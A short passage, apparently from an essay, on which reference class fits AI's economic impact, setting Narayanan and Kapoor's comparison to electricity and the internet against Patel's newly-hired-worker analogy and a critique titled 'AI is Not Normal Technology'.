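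Much of the disagreement is about which reference class to use. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, computers and the internet, all of which took decades to change the economy. Patel compares it to a newly hired worker, who can be useful within weeks. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to the first comparison, arguing that AI's impact may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. If that is right, slow adoption in the first few years wouldn't show which comparison is better.
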